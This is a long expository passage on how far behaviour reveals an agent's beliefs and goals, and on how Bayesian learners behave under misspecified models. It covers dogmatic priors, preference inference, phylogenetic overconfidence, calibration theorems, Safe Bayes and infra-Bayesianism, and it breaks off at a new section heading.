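With $\varepsilon = 0.05$, the agent is about 95% sure that any departure from the policy $\pi$ leads to hell, so it values a departure at most at 0.048. Suppose its task is to predict a series of zeros and ones, and $\pi$ predicts every third digit correctly. The agent keeps following $\pi$ because it earns 1/3 on average, although random guessing would earn 1/2.

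Leike and Hutter call this a dogmatic prior. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) contains a version in which each environment has its own twin, identical until the agent departs from the policy. The theorem requires that the policy be computable and that its expected value stay above $\varepsilon$. If the agent has a finite lifetime, then for any policy, some dogmatic prior works. However, the threat has no effect on an agent that cares only about its next reward.

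In the guessing example, one rule was bad in every state, but Leike and Hutter proved that no policy is dominated across all computable environments. If a rival policy differs from $\pi$ at some point, there is an environment that gives a reward of 1 forever to an agent that follows $\pi$ at that point, and 0 forever to any other. The rival does worse than $\pi$ in that environment, so it does not dominate $\pi$. Because there are so many environments, the third premise is very nearly true even if the agent observes its rewards.

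### Telling goals from mistakes

Both results assume that the agent acts optimally on its beliefs. Real agents also make planning errors, which gives an interpreter a third thing to adjust. Armstrong and Mindermann studied this problem in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017) because some researchers hope that AI systems can learn what people want by observing them. In the paper, a "planner" is any function that turns a reward function into a policy. A person's planner includes all her biases and the effects of her false beliefs.

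Even an observer who knows the person's policy perfectly can't recover her reward function from it. Whatever reward function the observer proposes, there is a planner that turns it into the observed policy. Armstrong and Mindermann describe three degenerate pairs that fit any policy:

- The reward is always 0, and the planner produces the observed policy whatever the reward.
- The reward is 1 for each action the policy takes and 0 for every other action, and the planner maximises the immediate reward.
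- The reward is $-1$ for each action the policy takes and 0 for every other action, and the planner minimises the immediate reward.

A counting machine that can bet on the terms described earlier might abstain in state 1. One observer might conclude that its model has coins with chances of 0.6 and 0.4, so that a bet isn't worth the fee. Another might conclude that its model has the original coins, but that it dislikes betting as much as losing an extra 0.1 per bet. A third might think that it has the original coins and wants only its winnings, but mistakenly ignores expected gains below 0.1. The first observer attributes the abstention to a belief, the second to a goal and the third to a planning error.

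The ambiguity matters to anyone who wants to act on the person's behalf. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that if all we know about a reward function is that it fits her behaviour, maximising it could leave her with at least half of the greatest possible loss.

### Attributing goals and beliefs from behaviour

In two papers on Dennett's intentional stance, McGregor and colleagues ask which beliefs and goals an observer could attribute to a system whose outward behaviour she knows completely. They describe this behaviour with a transducer, which gives the probability of each output after any series of inputs and outputs.

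The observer then proposes a teleo-environment, an imagined environment that receives the system's actions, returns sensor values, and registers success or failure at each step, unseen by the system. If no other policy is more likely than the system's own to succeed at least once, the observer may attribute the teleo-environment to the system as its beliefs and goal.

McGregor and colleagues found that every system has at least one attribution of beliefs and a goal under which its behaviour is optimal. The attribution may be trivial, as when success is certain whatever the system does. They therefore also consider a stronger condition, that the system's policy is the only optimal one for the teleo-environment. In that case, the attributed beliefs and goal determine exactly what the system will do.

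They proved that a policy can meet this condition if and only if it is deterministic. For any deterministic policy, the observer can propose an environment in which the first departure from the policy removes all chance of success, much as the dogmatic prior does. A random policy can't be the only optimal one because it is a mixture of deterministic policies. Suppose a robot turns left or right on the toss of a coin and succeeds 60% of the time. Then "always left" or "always right" must succeed at least 60% of the time, so tossing the coin can at best tie with the better of the two.

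*Formalising the intentional stance 2* uses the problem of the absent-minded driver to give an exception for systems with limited memory. In a simple version, a driver has to pass one motorway exit and take the next to get home, but the exits look the same and he can't remember whether he has already passed one. If he always drives on or always exits, he never gets home. If he drives on with probability $c$ at each exit, he gets home with probability $c(1-c)$, which is highest at $c = 1/2$. Among policies without memory, the only optimal one is therefore random.

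Even when an attribution determines an agent's behaviour, other attributions can explain the same behaviour. In classic theorems of decision theory, a person's preferences among gambles determine her utilities except for the zero point and the unit, as with a temperature scale. McGregor and colleagues, by contrast, start from behaviour alone, and teleo-environments of entirely different character can explain the same behaviour. Their framework doesn't rank these explanations. The researchers suspect that it would rarely be fruitful to explain a real agent by the belief that it will fail unless it acts exactly as it does, but their framework can't exclude this explanation.

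This is a problem for any test meant to detect agents from their behaviour. *Formalising the intentional stance 2* discusses *Agents and Devices* (2018), in which Laurent Orseau and his co-authors describe algorithms for telling agents from devices and inferring the agents' goals. The algorithms require a well-defined class of each in advance. McGregor and colleagues doubt that behaviour can separate the two in principle, because every deterministic device behaves optimally for some goal.

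### What bets reveal when we know the stakes

So far the interpreter has been free to choose nearly everything. If we fix the goal and the kind of model, we can learn a good deal about the rest from behaviour. Suppose we know that the betting machine's goal is its winnings, that it pays a fee of 0.2 per bet, and that it has an even prior over two coins, which give $+1$ with probabilities $p$ and $1-p$, where $p > 1/2$.

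As we saw, betting on $+1$ in state 1 is then optimal only if $(2p-1)^2 > 0.2$, so $p$ must be above about 0.724. The bet doesn't tell us whether $p$ is 0.75 or 0.95. Economists call this partial identification, because the evidence narrows the range of possible values without settling on one. The same calculation for other states gives a range for each policy:

| Positive states in which the machine bets | Range of $p$ |
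|---|---|
| All, from state 1 | Above 0.724 |
| From state 2 | 0.667 to 0.724 |
| From state 3 | 0.642 to 0.667 |
| None | 0.6 or below |

With an uneven prior, the bet in state 1 can be optimal for a smaller $p$. For example, if the chances are 0.65 and 0.35 and the prior odds are 3 to 1 for coin A, betting on $+1$ in that state is optimal. But in state $-1$ the odds still favour coin A by about 1.6 to 1, so the machine should abstain, whereas the original machine bets on $-1$. Any prior that makes one of these bets easier to justify makes the other harder by the same factor. A machine that makes both bets must therefore have a $p$ above 0.724, whatever its prior.

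If we don't know the fee, we lose most of this information. Coins with chances of 0.6 and 0.4 justify the bet in state 1 if the fee is below 0.04, and any $p$ above one half also justifies it if the fee is low enough.

The objection's conclusion therefore doesn't follow for every claim of optimality. We learn almost nothing about a machine from being told that its behaviour is optimal for some model and some goal. But the claim that this machine's policy is optimal for coins with chances of 0.75 and 0.25, an even prior and a fee of 0.2 could easily have been false, because most policies would not be.

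### What internal states rule out

We also narrowed the range by using the machine's internal dynamics. Because the machine stores only the difference $k$, a consistent model with two different coins must give them chances that add up to 1. An observer who saw only the bets could not assume this.

Some machines don't solve any POMDP. Virgo and colleagues proved that a finite machine that can move from any state to any other on any input has only trivial interpretations, in which its belief is the same in every state. The proof still works if the machine has outputs. In Biehl and Virgo's definition, the optimal policy assigns one action to each belief, so a machine with only trivial interpretations would have to give the same output in every state to solve a POMDP. If random faults can move a thermostat from any state to any other, and it turns the boiler on in some states and off in others,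 it isn't an agent under this definition. It would still have a trivial teleo-environment if judged by its behaviour alone.

This reply is much weaker for deterministic machines. Suppose a machine has finitely many inputs, and we attribute to it a world whose hidden states are copies of its own states. In this model, all inputs are equally likely, and the hidden state changes by the same rule as the machine's state. We interpret each machine state as certainty about the matching hidden state, and set the reward to 1 for the output the machine gives in that state and 0 for any other.

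Every update is then consistent, because the machine and the imagined copy always change together. Every output is also the only optimal one. This works for any deterministic machine with finitely many inputs, including the limited counter that failed as a reasoner about two ordinary coins. A machine's internal dynamics can therefore refute a particular model, but they don't refute the third premise for these machines.

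### Choosing among the interpretations

Modelling the world as a copy of the machine seems as useless as claiming that a lectern wants to stay where it is. An obvious response is to prefer simpler interpretations. Armstrong and Mindermann tested this using Kolmogorov complexity, which measures how simple something is by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it.

Choosing the simplest interpretation favours the wrong ones. Any pair of a planner and a reward function contains enough information to reproduce the policy, so no pair can be much simpler than the policy. The three degenerate pairs add almost nothing to the policy, so they are among the simplest. We also can't use simplicity to distinguish what a person wants from what she wants to avoid, because reversing both her reward function and her planner leaves the policy the same and hardly changes the complexity.

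Armstrong and Mindermann argue that the interpretations people find reasonable are more complex because they have to describe many biases in detail. For example, irrelevant numbers can influence how much people will pay for goods, and a full account would have to explain why this effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. This part of their case is a conjecture supported by qualitative arguments. The measure of complexity also depends on the programming language, and they assume a "reasonable" one. Leike and Hutter faced the same problem with priors. They consider dogmatic priors unnatural, but if we require a prior to be simple, we still have to choose the reference language.

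A better reason to reject degenerate interpretations is that they don't predict anything new. Suppose the betting machine can see the fee before each round, and we have watched it only at a fee of 0.2. If it has the original coins and wants its winnings, then at a fee of 0.3 it should abstain in state 1, where a bet would lose 0.05 on average, and bet in state 2, where it would gain 0.10. If we instead assume it is rewarded for doing whatever it did before, we can't predict what it will do at the new fee. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem doesn't conflict with this, because their observer already knows the whole policy and has nothing left to predict.

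Information about a system's origin can also narrow the choice of interpretation. If a satnav's designers programmed it to find the fastest route on a stored map, we have good reason to say that it had the wrong map rather than that it was aiming for the steps. The interpreter is then no longer free to choose, so the second premise fails.

Virgo and colleagues mention evolution alongside design, but evolution is the harder case. Armstrong and Mindermann object to explaining human biases as optimal in our ancestors' environments, because this would require human goals to be roughly the same as evolution's, which they say is certainly not the case. For example, a couple who use contraception are not mistaken about what they want, even though they are avoiding reproduction.

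People nonetheless often agree about what others want and when others are being irrational. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions, beyond what observation and simplicity provide, about which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational. They call these "normative assumptions".

### The dispute over Bayesian models of the mind

Cognitive scientists have had a similar argument about human beings. Since the 1990s, many have explained perception and judgement by comparing people's behaviour with that of an ideal Bayesian. In *Bayesian Just-So Stories in Psychology and Neuroscience* (2012), Jeffrey Bowers and Colin Davis objected that such analyses can present almost any behaviour as optimal. If a model does not fit the data, a researcher can change the prior, the assumptions about the evidence or the goal until it does. They added that Bayesian models rarely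 predict behaviour better than simpler alternatives, and that there is little evidence that neurons carry out Bayesian calculations.

The size-weight illusion is a good test of this criticism. When people lift two objects of equal weight, the smaller one feels heavier. A Bayesian who expects large things to be heavy should judge the larger one heavier, so some researchers called the illusion "anti-Bayesian". In *The Size-Weight Illusion Is Not Anti-Bayesian After All* (2016), Megan Peters and her co-authors explained it with a new Bayesian model, in which people also infer how dense the objects are. This looks like the kind of rescue that Bowers and Davis had complained about, but the new model also made an untested prediction, which the researchers confirmed in an experiment.

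In *How the Bayesians Got Their Beliefs* (2012), Thomas Griffiths, Nick Chater and their co-authors replied to Bowers and Davis that Bayesian researchers do not generally claim that people are optimal. They saw Bayesian inference as a framework for building models, and thought researchers should test the individual models rather than the framework. A Bayesian model can explain why a behaviour makes sense under certain assumptions, even if the brain produces it by some means other than Bayesian inference.

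In some experiments, researchers can also fix the assumptions in advance. Konrad Körding and Daniel Wolpert did this in *Bayesian Integration in Sensorimotor Learning* (2004). Participants reached for a target without seeing their hand, while a cursor showed the hand's position shifted sideways by a random amount that averaged 1 centimetre. After many trials, the experimenters varied how clearly participants could see the cursor partway through the movement. The less clearly participants saw it, the more they corrected for the average shift instead of the one they had just seen, as Bayes' rule requires. The experimenters had chosen the distribution of shifts, so they could not adjust the prior afterwards to fit the results. They still had to assume that participants had learned this distribution.

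Bowers and Davis replied to Griffiths and his co-authors that many researchers do appear to claim that people are close to optimal, and to make claims about how the brain computes. They accepted that others use Bayesian models only to explain the purpose of a behaviour, but questioned the value of doing so.

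## Whether observation corrects a wrong model

Körding and Wolpert could assume that their participants had learned the distribution of shifts, because people who watch a process for long enough often come to predict it well. But an agent whose model doesn't include the true process among its possibilities may instead become more and more certain of something false. We can study this most simply in an agent that only observes, because its evidence doesn't depend on its actions.

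### When forecasts converge to the truth

David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved a strong positive result in *Merging of Opinions with Increasing Information* (1962). Let $Q(E)$ be the true probability of an event $E$, and $P(E)$ the probability that the agent assigns to it before it has observed anything. An event here can concern the whole infinite series of inputs, such as "+1 comes up infinitely often". The theorem requires absolute continuity, written $Q \ll P$:

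$$\text{for every event } E, \quad P(E) = 0 \;\Rightarrow\; Q(E) = 0.$$

So the agent must give positive probability to every event that has a real chance of happening. *The Role of Absolute Continuity in "Merging of Opinions" and "Rational Learning"* (Miller and Sanchirico, 1996) describes the corresponding condition for two agents as agreement about which events are possible.

If the condition holds, then with true probability 1,

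$$\sup_{E}\,\bigl|\,P(E \mid i_1,\dots,i_n) - Q(E \mid i_1,\dots,i_n)\,\bigr| \;\to\; 0 \quad \text{as } n \to \infty.$$

The expression on the left is the largest difference, over all events, between the agent's forecast and the true probability, given the first $n$ inputs. QuantEcon's *Merging of Opinions*, an economics lecture on the theorem, emphasises that this includes events about the entire future path, not only the next observation.

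An agent can meet the condition by giving the true process any positive prior probability. The counting machine does this when its inputs come from a coin with a 0.75 chance of $+1$. Its prior gives coin A a weight of one half, so it assigns every event at least half its true probability and never assigns zero to an event with positive true probability.

The condition fails with a 0.6 coin. The machine still gives positive probability to every finite series of inputs, so no input is subjectively impossible. But the share of $+1$ inputs almost surely tends to 0.6, and the two-coin model gives that limit probability zero because it allows only 0.75 and 0.25.

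The condition is sufficient for good forecasts but not necessary. The two-tally machine starts with a flat distribution over all biases, so it too gives zero probability to a long-run share of exactly 0.6. Yet its forecast for the next input tends to 0.6 if that is the coin's true bias. *Compatible Measures and Merging* explains such cases with a weaker kind of convergence, which concerns only the near future and most points in time. This convergence doesn't require the agent's prior to include the truth, as long as the prior is spread around it. The two-coin prior doesn't meet this requirement because it has nothing near 0.6.

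A coherent agent cannot check whether absolute continuity holds, because it would have to compare $P$ with $Q$, and it has only $P$. If the condition fails, the agent assigns probability zero to some event that has a real chance of happening. Its observations may never contradict this assignment, because a finite series of inputs is compatible with any long-run share.

Agreement with other agents isn't a reliable check either. Suppose two observers watch the 0.6 coin with the same two-coin model, but one starts with even odds and the other with odds of 3 to 1 for coin A. They will soon agree almost perfectly that the coin is A, and both will be wrong.

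### Settling on the closest hypothesis

Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, worked out what happens to beliefs like these. We measure how far a hypothesis is from the truth by the Kullback-Leibler divergence. If input $i$ has true probability $q(i)$ and hypothesis $h$ gives it probability $\phi(i \mid h)$, the divergence is

$$D(q \,\|\, h) = \sum_i q(i)\,\ln\frac{q(i)}{\phi(i \mid h)}.$$

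It is zero if the hypothesis gives every input its true probability, and positive otherwise. For the 0.6 coin, the two hypotheses have divergences of

$$D(q\,\|\,A) = 0.6\ln\frac{0.6}{0.75} + 0.4\ln\frac{0.4}{0.25} \approx 0.054,$$

$$D(q\,\|\,B) = 0.6\ln\frac{0.6}{0.25} + 0.4\ln\frac{0.4}{0.75} \approx 0.274.$$

This measure matters because Bayes' rule multiplies the odds of A against B by $\phi(i \mid A)/\phi(i \mid B)$ at each input. The log odds therefore grow by an average of 0.220 per toss, the difference between the two divergences. The average count after 100 tosses is 20, which gives odds of about 3.5 billion to 1 for coin A. The chance that the machine favours coin B after 100 tosses is below 2%.

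Berk proved that, under certain conditions, the posterior eventually concentrates on the hypothesis or hypotheses with the smallest divergence among those the prior allows. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006), in *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics*, proved a similar result for much richer models. They also showed that the speed of concentration depends on how large the model is and how much prior probability lies near its best hypotheses.

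Observation therefore improves the machine's beliefs, since coin A is closer to the truth than coin B. But its forecast tends to 0.75 rather than the true value of 0.6. Under the interpretation with coins of 0.6 and 0.4, the same machine would go through the same states, and its forecast would converge to the truth.

The closest hypothesis can still lead to bad decisions. If the true chance of $+1$ is 0.55, coin A remains the closer of the two, and the machine becomes practically certain that the coin is A. On the betting terms used earlier, it then expects to gain 0.30 per round by betting on $+1$, but loses 0.10 per round on average. Further tosses strengthen its belief in coin A, so it keeps betting.

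### Two equally wrong hypotheses

With a fair coin, both hypotheses have a divergence of about 0.144, so neither gains on the other on average. The count $k$ is a random walk. It goes up or down by one with equal probability and tends to move away from its starting point. After 100 tosses, the machine has a 76% chance of being at least 98.8% sure of a false hypothesis. After 10,000 tosses, the chance is about 98%.

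The count keeps returning to zero, so the machine's belief never settles. It alternates between near certainty of coin A and near certainty of coin B, but the periods between returns to zero become very long. For example, there is about an even chance that the count never touches zero between the 10,000th and the 20,000th toss. Someone who watched the machine during that time could easily mistake its steady belief for knowledge. Berk also gave an example in which the posterior does not converge.

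Yang and Zhu (2018), in *The good, the bad, and the ugly*, call this the fair-coin paradox. They use coins of 0.4 and 0.6, which is one of the counting machine's other interpretations. With these coins, the chance that the posterior probability lies between 1% and 99% falls as the data accumulate:

| Tosses of a fair coin | Chance of a posterior between 1% and 99% |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 27.2% |
| 10,000 | 8.8% |
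| 100,000 | 2.8% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.9% |

Hypotheses would rarely tie exactly in practice, so Yang and Zhu also replaced the 0.4 coin with a 0.42 coin. This hypothesis is slightly closer to the fair coin, so the posterior will eventually favor it. But after 1,000 tosses, the 0.6 coin still gets a posterior above 99% in 14.8% of data sets. The chance of such strong support for the worse hypothesis stays above 1% from 36 to 11,611 tosses.

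This happens only if one hypothesis is too high and the other is too low. When Yang and Zhu compared 0.4 with 0.42, which are both too low, the comparison favored the better hypothesis, 0.42, without this difficulty.

### Overconfidence about evolutionary trees

Yang and Zhu study coins to explain a problem in biology. Researchers use Bayesian methods to infer from DNA how species are related, and the posterior probability of an evolutionary tree, or of a branch of it, is usually close to 100%. The first such analysis, of five species of great apes, used only 739 DNA sites but gave its tree a probability of 0.9999. When researchers change the evolutionary model or the selection of species, they sometimes get conflicting trees with very high probabilities, which can't all be correct.

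Each hypothesis in these analyses combines a tree with assumptions about how DNA changes. The assumptions are always simplified, so every hypothesis is false, even the one with the right tree. Yang and Zhu simulated this situation with four species. Some sites in the simulated DNA changed faster than others, but the analysis assumed that all sites change at the same rate.

They first generated data from a "star tree", in which all four species split from a single point, and compared the three possible trees that have an internal branch. The data favoured none of these trees over the others, but the false assumption about rates made a short internal branch fit better than no branch, even with unlimited data. The three trees therefore remained distinct and equally wrong, and with enough data one of them received nearly all the probability in each data set, much as one coin does in the fair-coin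 example.

In a more realistic test, one of the three trees was true, but its internal branch was very short. Yang and Zhu generated 1,000 data sets of each length:

| DNA sites | Data sets in which a wrong tree got over 99% |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3.8% |
| 10,000 | 16.6% |
| 100,000 | 9.7% |
| 1,000,000 | 0% |

With enough data, the analysis converges on the correct tree, because the hypothesis that contains it is closest to the truth. But a biologist who increased her data from 1,000 to 10,000 sites would be more likely to end up almost certain of a wrong tree.

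The high probabilities in real studies might also arise because neighbouring sites influence each other, so that an analysis treating them as independent counts the same evidence more than once. Yang and Zhu doubt that this is the main cause. Dependence between sites should affect protein-coding genes most strongly, but non-coding regions produce more extreme probabilities. Their simulations show that nearly equally wrong hypotheses are enough to produce the effect, but not how much of the overconfidence in published trees comes from such hypotheses.

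### When more hypotheses make things worse

In the examples so far, the agent finds the closest hypothesis once it has enough data. Grünwald and van Ommen (2014), in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, show that this can take far longer than it would with a correct model. They study linear regression, which models an outcome as a weighted sum of other variables plus random noise.

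Their main experiment has 50 candidate variables, of which only the first four matter, with a weight of 0.1 each. The prior covers models that use any number of the variables, from none to all 50. All of these models assume that the noise has the same variance everywhere, and there are two versions of the data:

- In the first, this assumption is correct, and the variance of the noise is 1/40.
- In the second, a fair coin decides the kind of each data point. If it lands heads, all the variables and the outcome are exactly zero. If it lands tails, the point is generated as before, but with a noise variance of 1/20.

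The zero points look helpful because they lie exactly on the line the statistician is trying to find. In the second version, the four-variable model still contains the right weights and is the closest hypothesis. Only the assumption about the noise is wrong.

Standard Bayesian inference, averaged over 30 runs, did very well with the correct model. With the wrong one, it favoured models with too many variables, predicted badly and underestimated its errors, recovering only at very large sample sizes. When the experimenters increased the number of candidate variables to 100, results with the correct model did not noticeably change, but recovery with the wrong model took even more data. They suspect that with infinitely many candidate variables inference would never recover, although they did not prove this.

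This happens because Bayes' rule scores hypotheses by the probability they gave to the data, and an average of many hypotheses can score better than any single one. Here the average of many complicated models gives precise predictions at the zero points, where the models agree, and vague ones elsewhere, where they differ. That matches the real pattern of the noise, which no single model in the set can represent. The posterior therefore spreads over complicated models, although they are worse at predicting the outcome itself.

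Grünwald and van Ommen admit that they chose their data to produce the problem, and they do not establish how often it occurs in practice. Their result still corrects a common belief about Berk's theorem. The theorems that guarantee convergence to the closest hypothesis require stronger conditions when the model is wrong than when it is correct, and even a standard regression can behave as if convergence were not guaranteed.

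### Why a coherent agent expects to be well calibrated

A forecaster is well calibrated if, for example, it rains on 30% of the days for which he gave a 30% chance of rain. Dawid (1982), in *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian*, proved that a coherent forecaster who learns each outcome before he makes the next forecast must be certain that he will be well calibrated in the long run. He must be certain of this even if he knows of the cases above, which might make an ordinary person less confident in her own forecasts.

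Let $y_j$ be 1 if it rains on day $j$ and 0 if it doesn't, and let $\hat y_j$ be the probability of rain that he gave the day before. We may select days for a test by any rule that uses only what he knew when he made the forecast. Among the selected days up to day $n$, let $p_n$ be the proportion with rain and $f_n$ the average forecast. According to the theorem, if the rule selects infinitely many days, then the forecaster must give probability 1 to

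$$p_n - f_n \;\to\; 0.$$

The proof has four steps:

1. By the definition of a forecast, he expects the error $y_j - \hat y_j$ to be zero on average, given what he knows the day before.
2. Divide the error on the first selected day by 1, the error on the second by 2, and so on, and add up the results. He always expects the next total to equal the present one, which makes the total a martingale.
3. Each error has a variance of at most 1/4, so the variance of the total never exceeds $\tfrac14\left(1 + \tfrac14 + \tfrac19 + \dots\right) \approx 0.41$.
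4. A martingale with bounded variance converges to a finite limit with probability 1. A standard lemma then implies that the average error, $p_n - f_n$, tends to zero.

All the probabilities in this proof are the forecaster's own, so the theorem doesn't show that he will in fact be well calibrated. For example, the two-tally machine in the alternating world passes the simplest test, because its forecasts tend to one half and half of the inputs are $+1$. But it fails a more demanding kind of test suggested by Dawid, which checks only a selection of the inputs. If we select the inputs that follow a $+1$, none of them is $+1$, although the average forecast is still about one half. The machine's model gives probability zero to failing this test in the long run.

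The theorem requires feedback. Kadane and Lichtenstein (1982) point out in *A Subjectivist View of Calibration* that a coherent person who doesn't learn the outcomes as she goes along expects to be well calibrated only under further conditions.

Dawid found his own result disturbing. Suppose a forecaster names a temperature each day that he thinks the next day's maximum is equally likely to exceed or not, and over many days 80% of the maximums turn out higher. Raising his forecasts seems sensible but would be incoherent, because they already take the whole record into account. He has given tomorrow's maximum an even chance of exceeding the temperature he named, so he can't also give it an 80% chance. Dawid concluded that the forecaster should treat his own beliefs as he would a computer forecasting system, and replace them if they fail, even though this is incoherent.

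Joseph Kadane disagreed in a published comment on the paper. He argued that a forecaster with a complete set of coherent beliefs must already have decided how to respond to every possible record, and he saw no reason for the forecaster to change that response when one of those records occurs. He added that no finite record contradicts a claim about the infinite long run. Kadane considered coherence a very mild requirement, since a person could be coherent and still be sure that it will rain on every odd-numbered day and on no other.

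Kadane is right that the forecaster has not contradicted himself. But the forecaster has ruled out in advance that the record could show his whole way of forecasting to be mistaken, and real people have good reason to allow for that possibility.

Dawid had wondered whether some coherent set of beliefs might be well calibrated whatever happened, which would remove the conflict. Oakes (1985), in *Self-Calibrating Priors Do Not Exist*, proved that none can be. For any forecaster, we can describe a world where the chance of rain depends on his forecast. For example, rain has an 80% chance when he forecasts 30%, and a 20% chance when he forecasts 80%. A similar rule covers every other forecast, so he is never well calibrated.

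### Belot's charge of arrogance

In *Bayesian Orgulity* (2013), the philosopher Gordon Belot uses results of this kind to object to Bayesianism as a theory of rationality. He argues that the theory requires a kind of arrogance ("orgulity" is an old word for pride), because a rational agent has to be certain that she will converge to the truth.

One of his examples is an infinite series of zeros and ones that an agent sees one digit at a time. She wants to know whether it is the binary expansion of a rational number, which means that it eventually repeats the same pattern forever. Suppose she is open-minded, so that suitable further digits could always persuade her either way. We could show her a repeating pattern until she is confident that the number is rational, then irregular digits until she is confident that it isn't, then another repeating pattern, and so on forever. She would then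 become confident infinitely many times that the number is rational, even though the complete series never settles into a repeating pattern.

Belot shows that such an agent fails on infinitely many series, which are typical in a topological sense. Yet the convergence theorems require her to be certain beforehand that she won't meet any of them. The counting machine is in the same position when it observes a fair coin. It switches between the two coins forever, although the probability of this under its model is zero.

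Belot's critics have defended the Bayesian agent in three ways. Simon Huttegger, in *Bayesian Convergence to the Truth and the Metaphysics of Possible Worlds*, replies that we should understand convergence as a statement about learning from a large but finite number of observations. An agent can then expect to come close to the truth without claiming anything about infinite series of observations. This claim is more modest, but her expectation still depends on her own model. Before the first toss, the counting machine expects to be almost certain of the right coin after 100 tosses, but if the coin is fair, that expectation will be wrong too.

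In *Standards for Modest Bayesian Credences*, Cisewski, Kadane and colleagues reject Belot's topological standard as self-defeating. In the topologically typical series, the proportion of ones never settles down. An agent who expected such a series would have to hold, before seeing any data, the extreme belief that there will be no stable frequency. They propose instead that modesty means responding to evidence, so that people with rival opinions can settle their disputes by observing new facts together. They base this on the theorem of Blackwell and Dubins. Their standard is reasonable for disputes between scientists, but the two observers of the 0.6 coin show that people can settle a dispute and agree on a falsehood.

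The last reply is to give up countable additivity, the rule that the probabilities of infinitely many mutually exclusive events add up to the probability that one of them happens. The convergence theorems depend on this rule, and without it an agent may doubt that she will converge. Gong and colleagues examined two proposals for "modest" beliefs that came out of the debate. They found that both proposals support what they call deceptive credences, with which an agent can become certain of a false hypothesis as her evidence grows, and they deny that such credences are modest.

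These replies concern whether an agent may rationally be confident that she will find the truth, but none of them gives her a way to discover that her model is wrong.

### Checking the model from outside

Statisticians can find out whether a model is wrong, but they have to use checks from outside the model. Andrew Gelman and Cosma Shalizi defend this practice in *Philosophy and the Practice of Bayesian Statistics* (2013). In their view, Bayes' rule is a way to draw conclusions within a model, and a researcher can't use it to discover that all her hypotheses are wrong. They recommend that she simulate new data from the fitted model, compare them with the real data, and revise the model if the two differ in an important respect. Statisticians call this comparison a posterior predictive check.

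Suppose a fair coin has given 52 inputs of $+1$ and 48 of $-1$. The count is 4, and the counting machine assigns coin A a probability of 98.8%. But if we simulate 100 tosses of either coin in its model, the count ends up within 4 of zero in less than one in a million runs. An observer who makes this comparison will reject both hypotheses.

The machine can't make the comparison because it stores only the count, not the number of tosses. So the check requires someone who has recorded the number of tosses, which the machine doesn't need to form its beliefs.

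An obvious alternative is to add the missing hypothesis and keep using Bayes' rule. If the prior also included a fair coin with the same weight as the other two, the odds favoring it over coin A after these 100 tosses would be nearly 200,000 to 1. *Dissolving the star-tree paradox* defends doing the same for evolutionary trees by giving the star tree itself some prior probability. Yang and Zhu object that several species splitting at exactly the same time may be biologically implausible, and that the results become extremely sensitive to the prior. The solution also works only if someone already suspects what is missing.

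Checks can find errors that nobody suspected, but only in the features that the researcher compares. *Posterior simulation-based calibration tests of phylogenetic dating methods* gives an example from a study of horseflies. The method recovered most of the parameters well from data simulated from the model, but this kind of test only shows that the inference works if the model is true. The researchers found the misspecification when they compared trees inferred from the real data with trees simulated from the fitted model. The two sets of trees differed slightly in the relative lengths of their outer and inner branches.

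Dawid accepted that such checks were unavoidable, but he knew of no clear principles for deciding which ones to make. He also saw no guarantee that a forecaster who revised his beliefs in this way would do better than one who remained coherent.

### Learning more slowly

Grünwald and van Ommen propose to change the updating rule instead. They raise the probability of the data to a power $\eta$, called the learning rate, before they apply Bayes' rule:

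$$\Pr(h \mid \text{data}) \;\propto\; \Pr(\text{data} \mid h)^{\eta}\;\Pr(h).$$

With $\eta = 1$ this is the ordinary rule, and with $\eta = 0$ the agent learns nothing. Values in between make it learn more cautiously.

The learning rate $\eta$ is hard to choose. If we treat it as another unknown and estimate it by Bayesian methods, the result tends to be close to 1, which doesn't help. Their "Safe Bayesian" method tries a series of values from 1 down to 1/256. For each value, it goes through the data in order and calculates how badly a hypothesis drawn at random from the current posterior would predict the next data point. It then selects the value with the lowest total loss. This penalises a posterior that predicts well only as an average of many poor hypotheses, the kind that caused the trouble in their regression.

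In the experiment with the wrong model, the method quickly found the right four variables. It needed about twice as much data as with the correct model, which is as good as one could expect when half the points carry almost no information. When the model was correct, the method did only slightly worse than ordinary Bayesian inference.

Slower learning is less helpful to the counting machine. With $\eta = 1/2$, state 4 stands for a belief of 0.90 in coin A instead of 0.988. After 100 tosses of a fair coin, this lower rate reduces the chance that the machine is at least 98.8% sure of a false hypothesis from 76% to 48%, but after 10,000 tosses the chance is about 94% even at the lower rate. The Safe Bayesian method does not favor a low rate here, because both hypotheses predict a fair coin equally badly and all learning rates therefore have the same expected loss.

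An agent with a learning rate below 1 does not update as its own model requires, so it fails the consistency test for that model, though it may pass the test for another. For example, with $\eta = 1/2$, the counting machine has exactly the beliefs of an ordinary Bayesian whose model gives the coins chances of about 0.63 and 0.37.

### Hypotheses that leave questions open

Both remedies still require each hypothesis to assign a probability to every possible observation. Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel dropped this requirement in infra-Bayesianism, which they introduced in 2020. In this theory, a hypothesis is roughly a set of probability distributions. The agent judges each policy by its lowest expected reward across the distributions in the set, and chooses the policy with the highest such value.

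This allows a hypothesis to describe one part of the world and leave the rest open. Suppose every second input to the counting machine is $+1$, and the others come from a process too complicated for any hypothesis to describe. An ordinary Bayesian has to model the complicated inputs too, and because that model will be wrong, the agent isn't guaranteed to learn the simple pattern. An infra-Bayesian agent can have the hypothesis "every second input is $+1$, and the others may be anything". On the earlier betting terms, it would bet on every second input, gain 0.80 each time and abstain from the other bets.

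The same caution keeps it from losing money on the fair coin. If its hypothesis is that the chance of $+1$ is always between 0.4 and 0.6, a bet on either result would lose 0.40 on average in the worst case, so it abstains. The original betting machine loses money in that world because it becomes too confident.

The agent's guarantees hold only if the true process belongs to one of its sets. Strict alternation, for example, doesn't fit the hypothesis that the chance is always between 0.4 and 0.6. The agent could avoid excluding the true process by allowing every possible process, but then it would never bet, even on a perfectly regular series.

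## When the agent's actions shape its evidence

The counting machine receives the same inputs whatever it believes and whether or not it bets, but most agents' actions affect what they observe. A driver who thinks a lane is usually blocked takes another route, so she never sees whether the lane is open and misses the evidence that could change her belief.

An agent can get stuck in this loop in two ways. Its model may fit everything it observes and be wrong only about actions it never takes. Or the model may fit the observations badly, but the agent keeps it because every alternative it considers fits them worse.

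### Beliefs that nothing contradicts

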